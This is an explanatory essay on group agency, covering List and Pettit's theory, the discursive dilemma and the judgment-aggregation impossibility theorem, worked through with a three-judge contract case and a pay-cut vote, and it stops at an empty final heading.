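# Group agency: whether a collective can hold attitudes its members lack

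## What it means for a group to have an attitude

Group agency is the idea that an organised group, such as a company, a court or a state, can be an agent, with beliefs and goals of its own on which it acts. Everyday speech often seems to assume this, as in "the company wants to leave the market." That sentence might mean that the chief executive wants to leave, or that most of the board does. But if most of the directors would privately rather stay, then either the sentence is false or a company can want something that the people who make it up do not.

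The best-known defence of the idea that a group can hold attitudes its members lack is *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. They do not believe in a collective spirit separate from the group's members. In *Group agency and social ontology*, a short summary of the book, List describes group agency as having "individualistic" foundations, but maintains that good social science often has to ascribe beliefs and goals to the group itself. Critics doubt that these two claims are compatible.

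### Agents and group agents

Philosophers use "attitude" to mean a state, such as a belief, desire, goal or intention, that is directed at a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. For example, believing that sales are falling and fearing that sales are falling are two attitudes to the same proposition.

An agent needs at least three things: states that represent how the world is (the belief that there is tea in the kitchen), states that motivate it by setting out how the world should be (the desire for tea), and a capacity to act on the two together (walking to the kitchen). These must be somewhat consistent with one another. The tea example comes from List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). People fall short of perfect rationality all the time but remain agents, because their lapses are local and because everyone presumes from the start that human beings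 have beliefs and desires. There is no such presumption for groups, and List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes* (2014) puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a given group is an agent. If the group's behaviour makes no sense as the pursuit of goals in the light of beliefs, the right conclusion is that it is not an agent, rather than that it is an irrational one.

The definition deliberately leaves out consciousness and biology, so cats meet it, a sophisticated robot could meet it, and even a thermostat meets it in a trivial way, which List accepts. It rests on functionalism, the view that a state is a belief because of what it does, not what it is made of. In the company's case, the board has adopted a forecast of falling sales and approved a plan to close the branch by December, and its managers are cancelling leases. If a more favourable forecast would have led them to keep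 the leases, then the forecast functions as the company's belief and the plan as its goal. A group agent is an organised group whose members' contributions produce states of this kind and carry out the actions that follow from them. Philosophers who think that a mind requires conscious experience will object to this definition, and nothing later in List and Pettit's argument will persuade them.

Most gatherings of people are not group agents. The pedestrians on a street form a mere collection, and ascribing a goal to them explains nothing. A stampede has dramatic effects, but List compares it to an avalanche because it is a by-product of what individuals do to one another. Workers on strike and villagers who dig a well together are harder cases because they coordinate and may share an intention, but List still locates the agency in the individuals. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert, whose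 account of groups that jointly accept a view is the main rival to List and Pettit's, holds that people who act together already create a "plural subject". List objects that this needlessly posits a new subject for every shared walk.

Unlike the strikers, an organisation has standing procedures, such as boards, committees and votes, that turn what its members think and do into a position on which the whole acts. It usually also outlives its members. The US Supreme Court has replaced all of its original justices many times over and still treats their rulings as its own. Long life is a sign of organisation, but group agency doesn't require it. Three judges who sit together for a single case could form a group agent. A queue could not, even if it lasted all day while the people in it changed, because it has no procedures for forming a shared position.

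### Aggregate, common and corporate attitudes

Even when a group is organised, a statement about what it thinks may have nothing to do with agency. List distinguishes three kinds of collective attitude that people conflate in ordinary talk.

An aggregate attitude is an observer's summary of the members' attitudes, produced by a rule such as a majority count or an average. List's most detailed example is the Iowa Presidential Election Market, where people trade bets on who will win the White House. A Democratic bet pays one dollar if the Democrat wins and nothing otherwise. A trader who is indifferent to risk and puts the Democrat's chance at 0.6 will pay up to 60 cents for the bet, which is its expected value. When the price is 60 cents, commentators report that "the market" gives the Democrat a 60 per cent chance, and they can say this without thinking of the market as an agent.

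A group's aggregate opinion can be one that no member holds. If half of a group puts the chance of an event at 0.4 and the other half puts it at 0.8, the average is 0.6, which is nobody's estimate. Because such mismatches arise so easily, a "group view" that differs from every member's view is interesting only if the group acts on it.

A common attitude is one that every member holds, that every member believes the others hold, that every member believes the others believe the others hold, and so on without end. The example of two generals shows why the endless chain matters. They will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone, and they can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may catch. When the first general sends a plan, he cannot know that it arrived. If the second confirms it, the second cannot know that the confirmation arrived. However many messages get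 through, the chain stops after finitely many steps, so neither general can safely attack.

A group can appear to have a common attitude when its members misjudge what the others think, and this can look a good deal like group agency. List cites a survey finding that in 1968 most white American adults greatly exaggerated other whites' support for racial segregation. In such a population, people may go along with a practice because each supposes that the rest approve, and the group can behave as if it held a view that many of its members privately lack. But the only attitudes involved are the members' own, including their mistaken beliefs about one another.

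A corporate attitude belongs to the group as an agent and guides what the group does. In List's example, a state acts, through its intelligence services, on beliefs about matters most citizens have never thought about. This is the only kind of collective attitude that commits a speaker to the existence of a group agent, and the only kind that has to be reasonably consistent. Contradictory majorities in an opinion poll are only a curiosity, but a company that resolves both to leave a market and to expand in it cannot carry out both resolutions.

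### Supervenience and reduction

List and Pettit hold that corporate attitudes supervene on what the members think and do, but do not readily reduce to it. One class of properties supervenes on another when nothing can differ in the first without differing in the second. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* quotes David Lewis's shorter version, "no difference of one sort without differences of another sort". Reduction is a stronger relation, since it requires restating or explaining facts about a group's attitudes wholly through facts about its members.

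Lewis (1986) illustrated supervenience with a dot-matrix picture, which consists only of a dot or a blank at each point of a grid. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but two pictures with the same dots in the same places cannot differ in either property, so both properties supervene on the dots. Symmetry also reduces easily to the dots, because it means that every dot on the left has a dot at the mirrored point on the right.

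Clutter is harder to define in terms of dots. A great many arrangements are cluttered, and their dots may have nothing in common that anyone could write down as a rule. A grid of 100 by 100 points allows 2 to the power of 10,000 pictures, which is a finite number, so in principle one could define "cluttered" by listing every cluttered picture. The list would count as a reduction for someone who wants only an exact match between facts about clutter and facts about dots, but not for someone who wants to know why these pictures belong together, because it doesn't explain that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis’s Metaphysics* raises the worry that "reduction", left unanalysed, is too slippery for serious work, and some of the disagreement over group agency is about what should count as a reduction.

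For groups, supervenience means that a group's attitudes cannot differ without some difference in its members' attitudes or organisation. Two companies with the same rules and procedures, whose members all held the same views, could not want different things. Few parties to the debate deny this. List compares the relation to that between mind and brain as many philosophers conceive it, in which the mind cannot change without a change in the neurons, but mental states do not translate neatly into neural ones. A group's attitudes are likewise unlikely to translate neatly into its members' attitudes, because majority votes on linked questions can contradict one another, a problem called the discursive dilemma. To stay consistent, a group must let its judgment on one proposition depend on what its members think about several, so List and Pettit, in *Group agency and supervenience* (2006), call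 the dependence "set-wise".

### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that a group holds an attitude its members lack can mean more than one thing. Suppose a company with nine directors has judged that it should leave the market.

- Most members reject the attitude. Seven of the nine think that the company should stay.
- No member holds it. Some directors think that the company should stay and the others have no opinion, but not one thinks that it should leave.
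- Every member rejects it. All nine think that the company should stay.

If every member rejects a judgment and the members are consistent, the other two descriptions also hold. Those two are independent of each other. For example, if nine directors had no opinion, none of them would hold or oppose the company's judgment. Ignorance among the members does not by itself satisfy any of the three descriptions. In List's example of intelligence services, most citizens have never considered the matter, but at least a few officers presumably hold the belief.

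A group may adopt a set of judgments that no member accepts as a whole, even though each judgment in the set has many supporters. This is a much weaker result than a group adopting a single judgment that no member accepts, though the two are easy to confuse.

Greater distance between a group and its members does not always strengthen the case for group agents. *Groups as fictional agents* (Moen, 2023) describes a vote that shows this. Moen uses letters for the propositions, but here they concern the company, which now has three directors. The directors vote on two reasons for leaving, and the company will leave only if both pass.

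| | Demand is falling | If demand is falling, the company should leave | The company should leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | believes it, votes yes | yes | yes |
| Director B | believes it, votes no | no | no |
| Director C | believes it, votes no | no | no |
| Company | no | no | no |

All three directors believe that demand is falling. B and C care most about preventing an exit, and since they cannot be sure how the others will vote on the second reason, they vote against the first one too. The company ends up denying something that every one of its members believes. This is the strongest grade of divergence, but Moen explains it entirely by B and C misreporting their beliefs to get their way. Someone who looked only at the company would see an agent that inexplicably missed something obvious. A defender of group agency can reply that the company may still budget for steady demand,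 so that the false judgment functions as a belief whatever its origin. But the vote does show that how far a group's attitude diverges from its members' attitudes doesn't settle whether a group agent is needed to explain it.

### Realists, eliminativists and fictionalists

Realists, including List, Pettit and Deborah Tollefsen, hold that some groups are agents. List's argument has two premises. The first is that social scientists cannot make sense of how certain organisations behave without treating them as agents. Economists, for example, model the firm as a single profit-maximiser, and theorists of the Cold War modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. The second is that if we must ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to think it really has that property, just as the usefulness of electromagnetic fields in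 physics is a reason to believe they exist. The argument does not rest on experiments. Spiegel (2026) contrasts List and Pettit's conceptual and logical arguments with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's experiments on how human group behaviour arises.

Eliminativists reject the premise that talk of group agents is indispensable. Anthony Quinton wrote in 1975 that ascribing mental states to a group is "always an indirect way of ascribing such predicates to its members". List agrees about aggregate attitudes and holds that common attitudes also reduce straightforwardly to the attitudes of individuals, but that corporate attitudes do not. Moen's version of eliminativism is harder to answer, because Moen concedes that majority votes can contradict one another and that a group may therefore have to depart from them. But Moen attributes the departure to individuals rather than the group, since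 someone sets the agenda and the others vote strategically. Unlike neurons in a brain, members of a board try to influence the whole they belong to, so the comparison with mind and brain fails where List and Pettit need it.

This is a serious objection to any account that treats members as passive parts, but it proves less than Moen wants because Moen also treats sincere votes as strategic in a sense. If a member votes honestly on the reasons and so helps bring about an unwelcome conclusion, Moen infers that the member cared more about the reasons than about the conclusion. On that reading, almost any outcome counts as one the members preferred, so it is hard to say what evidence could count against the theory.

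Fictionalists think that talk of group agents is useful but not literally true. Pettit finds this view in Thomas Hobbes, for whom a group has no mind and speaks only through a representative, with the majority's voice counting as the voice of all. In 1976 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling called the firm a legal fiction that links contracts among individuals. Moen is also a fictionalist, and regards group agency as convenient shorthand for truths about the members.

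Pettit replied to the fictionalists in 2014, and Moen sets out the reply before contesting it. Against Hobbes, Pettit points out that majority votes on connected questions may be inconsistent, so the group's position cannot simply be what most members think. Other fictionalists treat group agency as a device for prediction, like a model in which country A "believes" that country B will cut its defence budget. Pettit answers that if treating a group as an agent reliably predicts what it does, there is no remaining sense in which its agency is a fiction. That answer relies on Daniel Dennett's view that to be an agent is simply to be predictable in this way. A fictionalist can reject this view, and can even grant that social science will always need to talk about group agents, while denying that this need makes such talk true.

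Group agents may also be both real and reducible to individuals, as the temperature of a gas is real although it is nothing beyond the motion of molecules. Sylvan argues in *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) that List and Pettit's central inference is invalid. They infer that facts about a group are hard to reduce to facts about individuals because the group must often believe what few of its members believe, and must let its judgment on one proposition depend on members' views about other propositions.

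## A three-judge court and a contract claim

A three-judge court shows how a group's judgment on one question can depend on what its members think about other questions. Suppose a plaintiff sues a defendant for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if the two had a valid contract and the defendant breached it. All three judges accept this rule but disagree about the facts.

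| | The contract was | Its terms were | The defendant is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | valid | kept | not liable |
| Judge B | invalid | broken | not liable |
| Judge C | valid | broken | liable |
| Majority | valid | broken | not liable |

None of the judges has reasoned badly. A thinks the defendant kept to a valid contract, B thinks the defendant broke the terms of an agreement that was never valid, and C thinks the contract was valid and the defendant broke it.

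The case comes from two law professors, Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. In *The Many as One* (2004), they describe two ways the court could reach a verdict. Under a premise-based procedure, the judges vote separately on whether there was a contract and whether the defendant breached it, and the defendant is liable if both votes pass. Both pass by two to one, so the defendant is liable. Under a conclusion-based procedure, the judges vote only on liability, and the defendant wins by two to one. The two procedures therefore produce opposite verdicts from the same judges' opinions.

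This happens because different majorities support the two premises. Judges A and C find a contract, while B and C find a breach. Pettit (2003) explains in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that the verdicts differ when the judges who belong to both majorities are not a majority of the court, and here only Judge C belongs to both.

If the court votes on the premises, it holds a view about liability that most of its members reject but C shares. C agrees with the court on all three questions, so a sceptic could say that the court has no opinion of its own here and that C's opinion simply won.

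### From the doctrinal paradox to the discursive dilemma

Kornhauser and Sager called the clash between the two procedures the doctrinal paradox, because legal doctrine links the questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces similar problems further back, to Poisson in 1837 and the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921.

Kornhauser and Sager's first example, in *Unpacking the Court* (1986), was a criminal appeal. The defendant asks for the conviction to be reversed on either of two grounds, a coerced confession or discrimination in jury selection. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third rejects both. Each ground fails two to one, so a court that votes ground by ground upholds the conviction, although two of its three judges believe the trial was unfair.

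Kornhauser and Sager thought that result unfair to the defendant, but they also saw an advantage in deciding each ground separately, because the court can then develop one clear doctrine about coerced confessions and apply it to later cases. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, makes the same point about the contract case. Voting on the conclusion respects the judges' final views, and voting on the premises gives the court a rationale, so ideally the two methods would always agree, as they do for a judge who sits alone. Legal scholars have not found a clear-cut solution. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, suggested that judges who face the paradox should hold a "metavote" on which method to use, after discussing matters such as how serious the consequences are and whether the outcome matters more than the reasons for it.

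Not every group with this pattern of votes has a problem. In an example from Kornhauser and Sager's later article, three friends are choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa care only about food quality, but Patricia thinks the bistro is better and Lisa prefers the ribs. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but wants to go to the bistro because it is round the corner. If the friends voted on reasons, quality would beat convenience and the rib restaurant would win on quality, although two of the three want the bistro. Nobody would think they had to eat ribs. Their preferences don't have to match any fact outside themselves, so they can simply count them. But a judge's finding that a contract was valid can be mistaken, and the court owes the parties an explanation of its ruling.

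Pettit argued that many groups other than courts owe such an account, and in 2001 he named their problem the discursive dilemma. Hiring committees, trusts bound by a founder's instructions and political parties all have to justify their decisions by shared reasons. Employees who vote on a pay cut can even reach a decision that every one of them rejects. The problem can also arise when the linked questions come up at different times, because a group's past decisions may settle what it ought to decide now.

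Pettit also noticed an option that the legal literature had neglected. The court could accept the majority votes on the contract and on liability, and infer that there was no breach. That would be as consistent as the premise-based verdict, and would also overrule only one majority. A group can therefore follow its members on every question and risk contradicting itself, or keep its judgments consistent and sometimes overrule its members. This is the underlying choice, rather than one between reasons and conclusions. Pettit calls it a dilemma because it is a hard choice and not, strictly, a paradox.

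### The impossibility theorem

One might suspect that majority voting is just a bad procedure and that a cleverer one would avoid the choice. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no procedure can avoid it while meeting a few conditions that majority voting seems to have in its favour. They consider any group of two or more people who must judge at least two separate propositions, p and q, together with "p and q" and the negations of all three. The procedure, or aggregation rule, takes in every member's judgments and yields the group's. It has to meet these conditions:

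- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of members' judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are complete and consistent.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if members swap their judgments with one another, so nobody's vote has special weight.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.
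- Complete and consistent output: for each proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation, and everything that the group accepts can be true together.

List and Pettit split the last condition more finely, into completeness, never accepting both a proposition and its negation, and accepting whatever follows from what one already accepts. They call universal domain "scarcely contestable", since a rule that worked only for certain combinations of votes would hardly be satisfactory. They concede that systematicity is more controversial.

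The three judges' votes are enough to prove the theorem for a group of three. Let p be "there was a valid contract" and q be "the defendant breached it". Anonymity means only the number of judges who accept a proposition matters, and systematicity means the same number must have the same effect for every proposition. Two judges accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both p and q". Only B accepts "not p", and only C accepts "p and q".

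If the support of two members is enough for the group to accept a proposition, then the group accepts p, q and "not both p and q", which cannot all be true.

Suppose instead that two supporters are not enough. Then the group does not accept p, so by completeness it must accept "not p", which has only one supporter. If one supporter is enough, the group must also accept "p and q", which has one supporter too. But "p and q" cannot be true if p is false. The conditions therefore conflict whether or not two supporters are enough, so no rule can meet them all.

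The proof doesn't depend on majority rule. It also applies to a rule that requires unanimity, and to one under which the minority wins. List and Pettit extend it to larger odd-numbered groups by adding members in pairs, one who accepts both p and q and one who rejects both, which keeps the support for p, q and "not both" equal. In a group with an even number of members, including a group of two, a tie on "p and q" is enough for the proof, because the rule must then accept both "p and q" and its negation, or neither.

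Setting a different threshold for each question, such as two votes for a contract and three for liability, would not guarantee complete and consistent judgments either. This follows from a 2007 theorem by Franz Dietrich and List, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. The theorem drops anonymity and weakens systematicity to independence, under which the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on the members' judgments on it, though not necessarily in the same way for each proposition. It also requires the group to accept whatever all its members accept. For a set of propositions like the court's, the only rules that meet these conditions and yield complete and consistent judgments for every combination of votes are dictatorships, in which the group always copies one particular member. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about combining people's rankings of three or more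 options is a special case, at least for rankings without ties.

### Ways out

A group that needs workable judgments has to give up at least one of the conditions. In the contract case, the court's verdict can depend on which one it gives up.

| Procedure | Result for the three judges | Condition given up |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | contract, breach, liable | systematicity |
| Conclusion-based | not liable, no view on the reasons | completeness and systematicity |
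| Sequential | depends on the order of voting | systematicity |
| Distance-based | three-way tie | systematicity |
| Supermajority | no judgment on any question | completeness |
| One judge decides | that judge's view | anonymity |

The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity because the votes on liability do not count towards the court's judgment on liability. Suppose Judge A now decides that there was no valid contract. A still thinks the defendant is not liable, so all three judges' views on liability are unchanged. But the court now finds, by two to one, that there was no contract, and the defendant wins. The court's judgment on liability depends on what the judges think about the contract and the breach, which is the "set-wise" dependence that List and Pettit describe.

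Under a conclusion-based procedure, the court reaches a verdict but, when the defendant wins, takes no position on why. The procedure also gives up systematicity, because two votes are enough to decide whether the defendant is liable but not whether there was a contract.

Which procedure is more accurate depends on which errors matter more. If most judges find the defendant liable, most must also accept that there was a contract, and most must accept that it was breached. A premise-based court therefore finds against the defendant whenever a conclusion-based court does, and in some other cases too. Kornhauser and Sager report results by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz that fit this. If judges are equally reliable on each issue, neither procedure is always better at reaching the truth, but conclusion-based voting is at least as good at avoiding false findings of liability,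 and premise-based voting is at least as good at avoiding false findings of no liability.

Degrees of confidence complicate the comparison. Suppose Judge C is 60 per cent sure that there was a contract and 60 per cent sure that the defendant breached it, and that the two questions are independent. C should then put the chance of both at 36 per cent, so even C should think the defendant is probably not liable. A premise-based vote would still go against the defendant. Kornhauser and Sager make this argument using the example of a panel of experts on climate policy, and conclude that a blanket preference for reasons over outcomes is unjustified. List and Pettit's theorem does not cover such cases because it treats every judgment as a yes or no.

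Under a sequential procedure, the group takes the questions in a fixed order, and earlier decisions constrain later ones. The plaintiff wins only if the court decides liability last, after it has accepted both the contract and the breach. If it decides liability earlier, the defendant wins, and the court has to deny the contract or the breach to stay consistent. Whoever chose the order would also have chosen the verdict, so Moen's complaint that someone sets the agenda is hard to dismiss here.

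A distance-based procedure selects the consistent set of judgments that departs least from the members' votes. The court has four consistent sets to choose from. Finding a contract, a breach and liability conflicts with four individual votes: A's on the breach, B's on the contract, and both of their votes on liability. Adopting A's set of judgments also conflicts with four votes, as does adopting B's. Finding neither a contract nor a breach conflicts with five. The three judges' own positions therefore tie, and the court needs a further rule to choose among them.

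Supermajority rules avoid contradiction by accepting fewer propositions. With k linked questions, the group accepts only what more than (k − 1)/k of its members accept. Fewer than 1/k of the members then reject any accepted proposition, so at least one member must accept all of them. Since that member is consistent, the group is too. For three questions the threshold is more than two thirds, so all three judges must agree. They are not unanimous on any question, so the court would accept nothing. List and Pettit say that a group that could act only on such wide agreement would usually be in "suspended animation".

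Larger groups may do better, but they must decide whether to accept what follows from their judgments. In a court of ten judges, seven might find a contract and seven a breach, with only four finding both. If the court infers liability, it accepts something that six of its members reject, and it gives up systematicity as well as completeness.

List and Pettit also consider relaxing universal domain. Majority voting gives consistent judgments if an odd number of members can stand in a line such that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other, because the majority then always agrees with the member in the middle. The three judges cannot form such a line. B alone denies the contract, A alone denies the breach, and C alone accepts liability, so each of them would have to stand at an end. Discussion might change their judgments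 enough to make such a line possible, but no procedure can guarantee that it will.

The remaining options are less attractive. The judges could let one judge decide everything, or only break deadlocks, as directors do in many companies. The court could also tolerate contradictions or refuse to draw conclusions from its judgments, but List and Pettit doubt that such judgments could guide action.

Groups that want to be both democratic and decisive would therefore most naturally give up systematicity, a step List and Pettit later made central to their account of group agency. But a group that does so still has to decide which propositions take priority. In a court, doctrine identifies the premises. Kornhauser and Sager describe a legislature in which a third of the members want to keep restrictions on abortion, a third want to ease them for the sake of equality, and a third for the sake of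 personal autonomy. Neither reason has a majority, so a premise-based vote keeps the restrictions. But the two thirds who want change may be more certain that the law is unjust than of any principle that explains why. It is then unclear why the principles should count as the premises.

### Do real groups meet the conditions?

An impossibility theorem can teach us about real groups if its conditions describe how groups work or set standards that groups ought to meet. Alexander and Morley (2021) argue in *Accounting for groups* that List and Pettit's conditions generally do neither. They accept only collective rationality, the requirement that a group's output be complete and consistent, as a reasonable standard, and even there they think a group may sometimes do well to put off a decision.

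Their evidence comes from the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes accounting rules used in more than a hundred countries. They draw on interviews with 21 people, conducted between 2009 and 2016, most of whom had worked for the board or its predecessor. They find that each condition fails:

- Universal domain: two people picked all fourteen of the first board members, who were largely "of like mind".
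- Collective rationality: the board withdrew a draft standard because its definition of a liability conflicted with the board's own framework, while another of its published standards used a very similar definition.
- Anonymity: a few forceful members dominated discussions, and some wrote passages for the staff who were supposed to draft proposals independently.
- Systematicity: the board's predecessor, under pressure to produce a set of standards within three years, adopted one copied almost word for word from its American counterpart and spent little time on the content.

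Alexander and Morley also doubt that groups should want to meet most of these conditions. A company has good reason to give its finance director's opinion on finance extra weight, and a board that regulates accounting does not need a procedure that could handle members who want to abolish financial reporting.

Some of this evidence does not bear on the theorem. Anonymity concerns how a rule counts votes, not why members voted as they did. If a forceful member persuades three colleagues over lunch, the board can still give every vote equal weight that afternoon. The copied standard shows that members voted for reasons other than the standard's content, but it does not show that the board's judgment on the standard depended on their votes on other questions. Like-minded people can also run into the dilemma. The three judges agree about the law, and A and B each differ from C on only one question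 of fact.

The failures don't by themselves count against List and Pettit's view, since their theorem implies that every group must fail at least one of the conditions. Members who write a group's constitution usually don't know who will join later, so they have good reason to want a procedure that can handle surprising combinations of views.

Alexander and Morley's more important objection is to the step from the theorem to group agents that nobody can explain through their members. As they reconstruct the argument, it assumes that a group can be reduced to its members only if it satisfies systematicity. The contract case seems to refute that assumption. The premise-based court violates systematicity, but the three judges' votes on the contract and the breach, together with their agreement to let the law settle the rest, completely explain its verdict. List and Pettit can reply that in a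 large organisation such explanations quickly become too complicated to be useful, and they describe the autonomy of groups as "epistemological rather than ontological". Alexander and Morley answer that irreducibility has traditionally meant more than being very hard to explain. They grant that irreducible group agents are possible, but think that List and Pettit must show that some exist.

### From a voting rule to a mind

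The theorem is about rules that combine several people's judgments into one set, and such rules can apply to people who do not form a group agent. A pollster could put the contract case to three strangers and combine their answers by the premise-based procedure. The result might be complete, consistent and contrary to what most of them think, but it would be only an aggregate attitude.

Pettit therefore needs a further argument to show that a group that votes can have a mind. He starts from the fact that many groups have a purpose. A group cannot pursue its purpose effectively, or keep the trust of its members and of outsiders, if its judgments contradict one another. So it is under pressure to make its judgments consistent as a whole and to stand by them later, even if that means overruling its members. By functionalist standards, a group that does this and acts accordingly has beliefs and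 intentions. Pettit allows that it would be an unusual subject, with no perception or memory of its own and with opinions only on the few matters that concern its purpose.

Someone who rejects functionalism can accept the theorem without taking this last step. Even for a functionalist, a single verdict is weak evidence, because it cannot show whether the court would find the same contract valid again.

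## Employees who vote on a pay cut

In the contract case, Judge C agreed with the court about everything, so a sceptic could treat the court's verdict as C's. Pettit describes another vote, in which a group decides against the judgment of every member. Three employees jointly own the company they work for and are considering a device meant to protect them from electrocution. They can afford it only by giving up a pay rise, which amounts to a pay cut. They agree that they should accept the cut if and only if the danger is serious, the device would work, and each of them could bear the loss.

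| | Serious danger? | Effective device? | Bearable loss? | Accept the pay cut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | yes | no | yes | no |
| Employee B | no | yes | yes | no |
| Employee C | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

If the employees talk it over and then vote on the pay cut itself, they reject it unanimously. If a chairperson takes a show of hands on each of the three reasons and lets logic settle the conclusion, they accept it. (An employee who saw this coming might vote insincerely, but suppose that all three vote as they judge.)

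A premise-based vote can go against every member only if there are at least three premises. Any two majorities in a group overlap, so when a group accepts two premises, at least one member accepts both and therefore the conclusion. Three majorities may have no member in common. In the company, each employee rejects a different premise, so only one employee votes against each premise, but every employee has a reason to reject the pay cut.

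Three employees can vote on three premises in 512 ways, and the company accepts the pay cut in 64 of them. Most of the employees oppose the cut in 42 of those 64 cases, but all three oppose it in only six. Real companies will not match these proportions, because people who work together don't vote at random.

### When a judgment becomes an intention

The vote gives the company a judgment about what it should do. People often make such judgments without acting on them, as when someone concludes that they ought to exercise but doesn't. Pettit thinks the company also has an intention, because the employees have adopted a procedure under which their votes on the three reasons commit the company to act. The chairperson can count the votes and announce that "our intention is fixed" without asking how anyone feels about the pay cut. Someone then cancels the rise and orders the device, trying another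 supplier if the first has run out. For a functionalist, the judgment has become an intention because it keeps the company working towards one result even when circumstances change.

The order of events matters to Pettit. When the votes settle the matter, no employee yet intends that the company accept the cut or intends to help carry it out. They form those intentions afterwards, because of what the company has decided, so the company's intention cannot consist of theirs.

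The employees differ from two people who decide to paint a house together. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, the two share an intention if each intends that they paint the house, each intends it because both do, and all of this is common knowledge between them. The employees don't meet the first condition when their votes are counted. Pettit also objects more generally to accounts of this kind, because mutual knowledge does not make a group rational. The members might all know and accept that the group will do whatever most of them want at the time, and such a group can easily contradict itself from one meeting to the next.

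### What the company's decision depends on

List and Pettit argue that a group's judgment on a proposition can depend on its members' judgments on other propositions too. In the company, as in the court, the dependence is set-wise, meaning that the group's judgments taken together depend on its members' judgments taken together.

One can check this by changing the votes on the premises while all three employees go on opposing the pay cut.

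| | Votes for "serious danger" | Votes for "effective device" | Votes for "bearable loss" | Votes for the pay cut | Company's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original votes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | accept |
| All three reject every premise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | reject |
| Only A changes, and only on the danger | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | reject |

The votes on the pay cut are the same in every row, but the company's decision changes, so the decision can't depend on those votes alone. In the last row, A has stopped believing that the danger is serious. A was already against the cut, but this one change of mind reverses the company's decision.

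If the employees held the same opinions but agreed to vote directly on the pay cut, the company would reject it. Pettit therefore counts the members' willingness to accept a certain procedure among the facts that determine the group's attitudes.

The impossibility theorem generalises this example, because it applies only to groups that settle each question separately. *Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality* (2006) questions whether set-wise supervenience is necessary ("doxastic" means "to do with belief"). It suggests on empirical grounds that systematic feedback between the group's rationality and some members' behavioural dispositions would probably be enough to demystify group agency. That may fit loosely run organisations, where people adjust to the group's position as it develops. The three employees' procedure settles everything in one step, so set-wise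 supervenience describes their case well.

### What "irreducible" could mean

List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitudes supervene on facts about its members but do not readily reduce to them. Whether the pay-cut case supports this conclusion depends on what reduction requires.

If reduction requires only that the company's attitudes can be derived from facts about the employees, they do reduce. Anyone who knows the procedure and the nine votes on the premises can work out what the company has decided, and a table with 512 rows would cover every possible combination of votes. Alexander and Morley argue that the judges' votes and their agreement on the law completely explain the court's verdict, and the same reasoning applies here. The decision is surprising because it goes against every employee's view, but it is no harder to derive.

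Reduction might instead require translating a sentence about the company into one about its employees that means the same thing, which is much harder. "The company intends to accept the pay cut" cannot mean that three particular premises each won two votes, because a company with a single director could have the same intention.

Pettit also argues that talk of what "we" think cannot be translated into talk of what named individuals think, or even into talk of what "I" think. Suppose a man reads in the minutes of a meeting that the safety officer has promised to order a device. He knows of the promise but may do nothing about it until he realises that he is the safety officer. Similarly, the employees might all know that a certain company has committed itself to a pay cut, but this will not guide their decisions unless they also know that they are that company.

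But Pettit also says that a complete impersonal description of the world would settle every truth about "I" and "we". So the failure of translation doesn't imply that anything exists beyond individuals and their relations. It also isn't unique to group agents. Two friends on a walk who have promised to be home by six also need to know that "we" made the promise, and List and Pettit don't regard them as a group agent.

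List and Pettit mostly rely on a third idea, that a group's attitudes explain its actions better than a description of its members would. Suppose an insurer asks why the company bought the device. One answer is that the company thought the danger serious, the device effective and the cost bearable. This answer would be correct for any of the 64 combinations of votes that lead to the purchase. The insurer can also learn from it what might have changed the decision. A list of votes contains more detail but makes this pattern harder to see.

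With only three employees, however, the list is short, and it shows that all three oppose the pay cut, which we could not learn from the company's reasons. They may well change the procedure before the next meeting, so someone who wants to predict what the company will do next year should look at the votes. So although this case shows the greatest divergence between a group and its members, it is poor evidence that we need to talk about the group. That need is more plausible in large organisations, where nobody could list all the members' relevant attitudes.

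### From set-wise dependence to a mind

Set-wise dependence is not enough to give a group a mind, since a pollster could combine strangers' answers by the same procedure. A group can also have consistent attitudes without it. If a company always adopts its founder's opinion, its judgment on each question depends only on the founder's judgment on that question. The company could still act on consistent beliefs and goals, although the founder would share them all.

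Pettit uses the pay-cut case more narrowly, to answer the charge of double counting. If the company's attitudes were only a summary of its employees' attitudes, counting the company as a fourth subject alongside three employees would be a mistake, like counting the total value of three coins as a fourth coin. Pettit replies that the company could not exist without its employees but can form attitudes that conflict with all of theirs. This removes one reason to deny that the company is an agent, but the reason to think it is one has to come from functionalism and from evidence that the company keeps its judgments consistent and acts on them.

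Pettit then argues that such groups are persons as well as agents. On this view, a person is an agent that can declare its beliefs and intentions and be held to them by others. If the company announces that it is accepting the pay cut because the danger is serious, and then refuses to train anyone to avoid electric shocks, people can fairly demand an explanation. Nobody could make that demand of the pollster's strangers as a body. This contrast holds whether or not we call the company a person. Pettit concedes that group persons are "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic", and a reader who thinks that persons must be conscious will regard his use of "person" as a stipulation.

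### Must a group's intention follow a rule?

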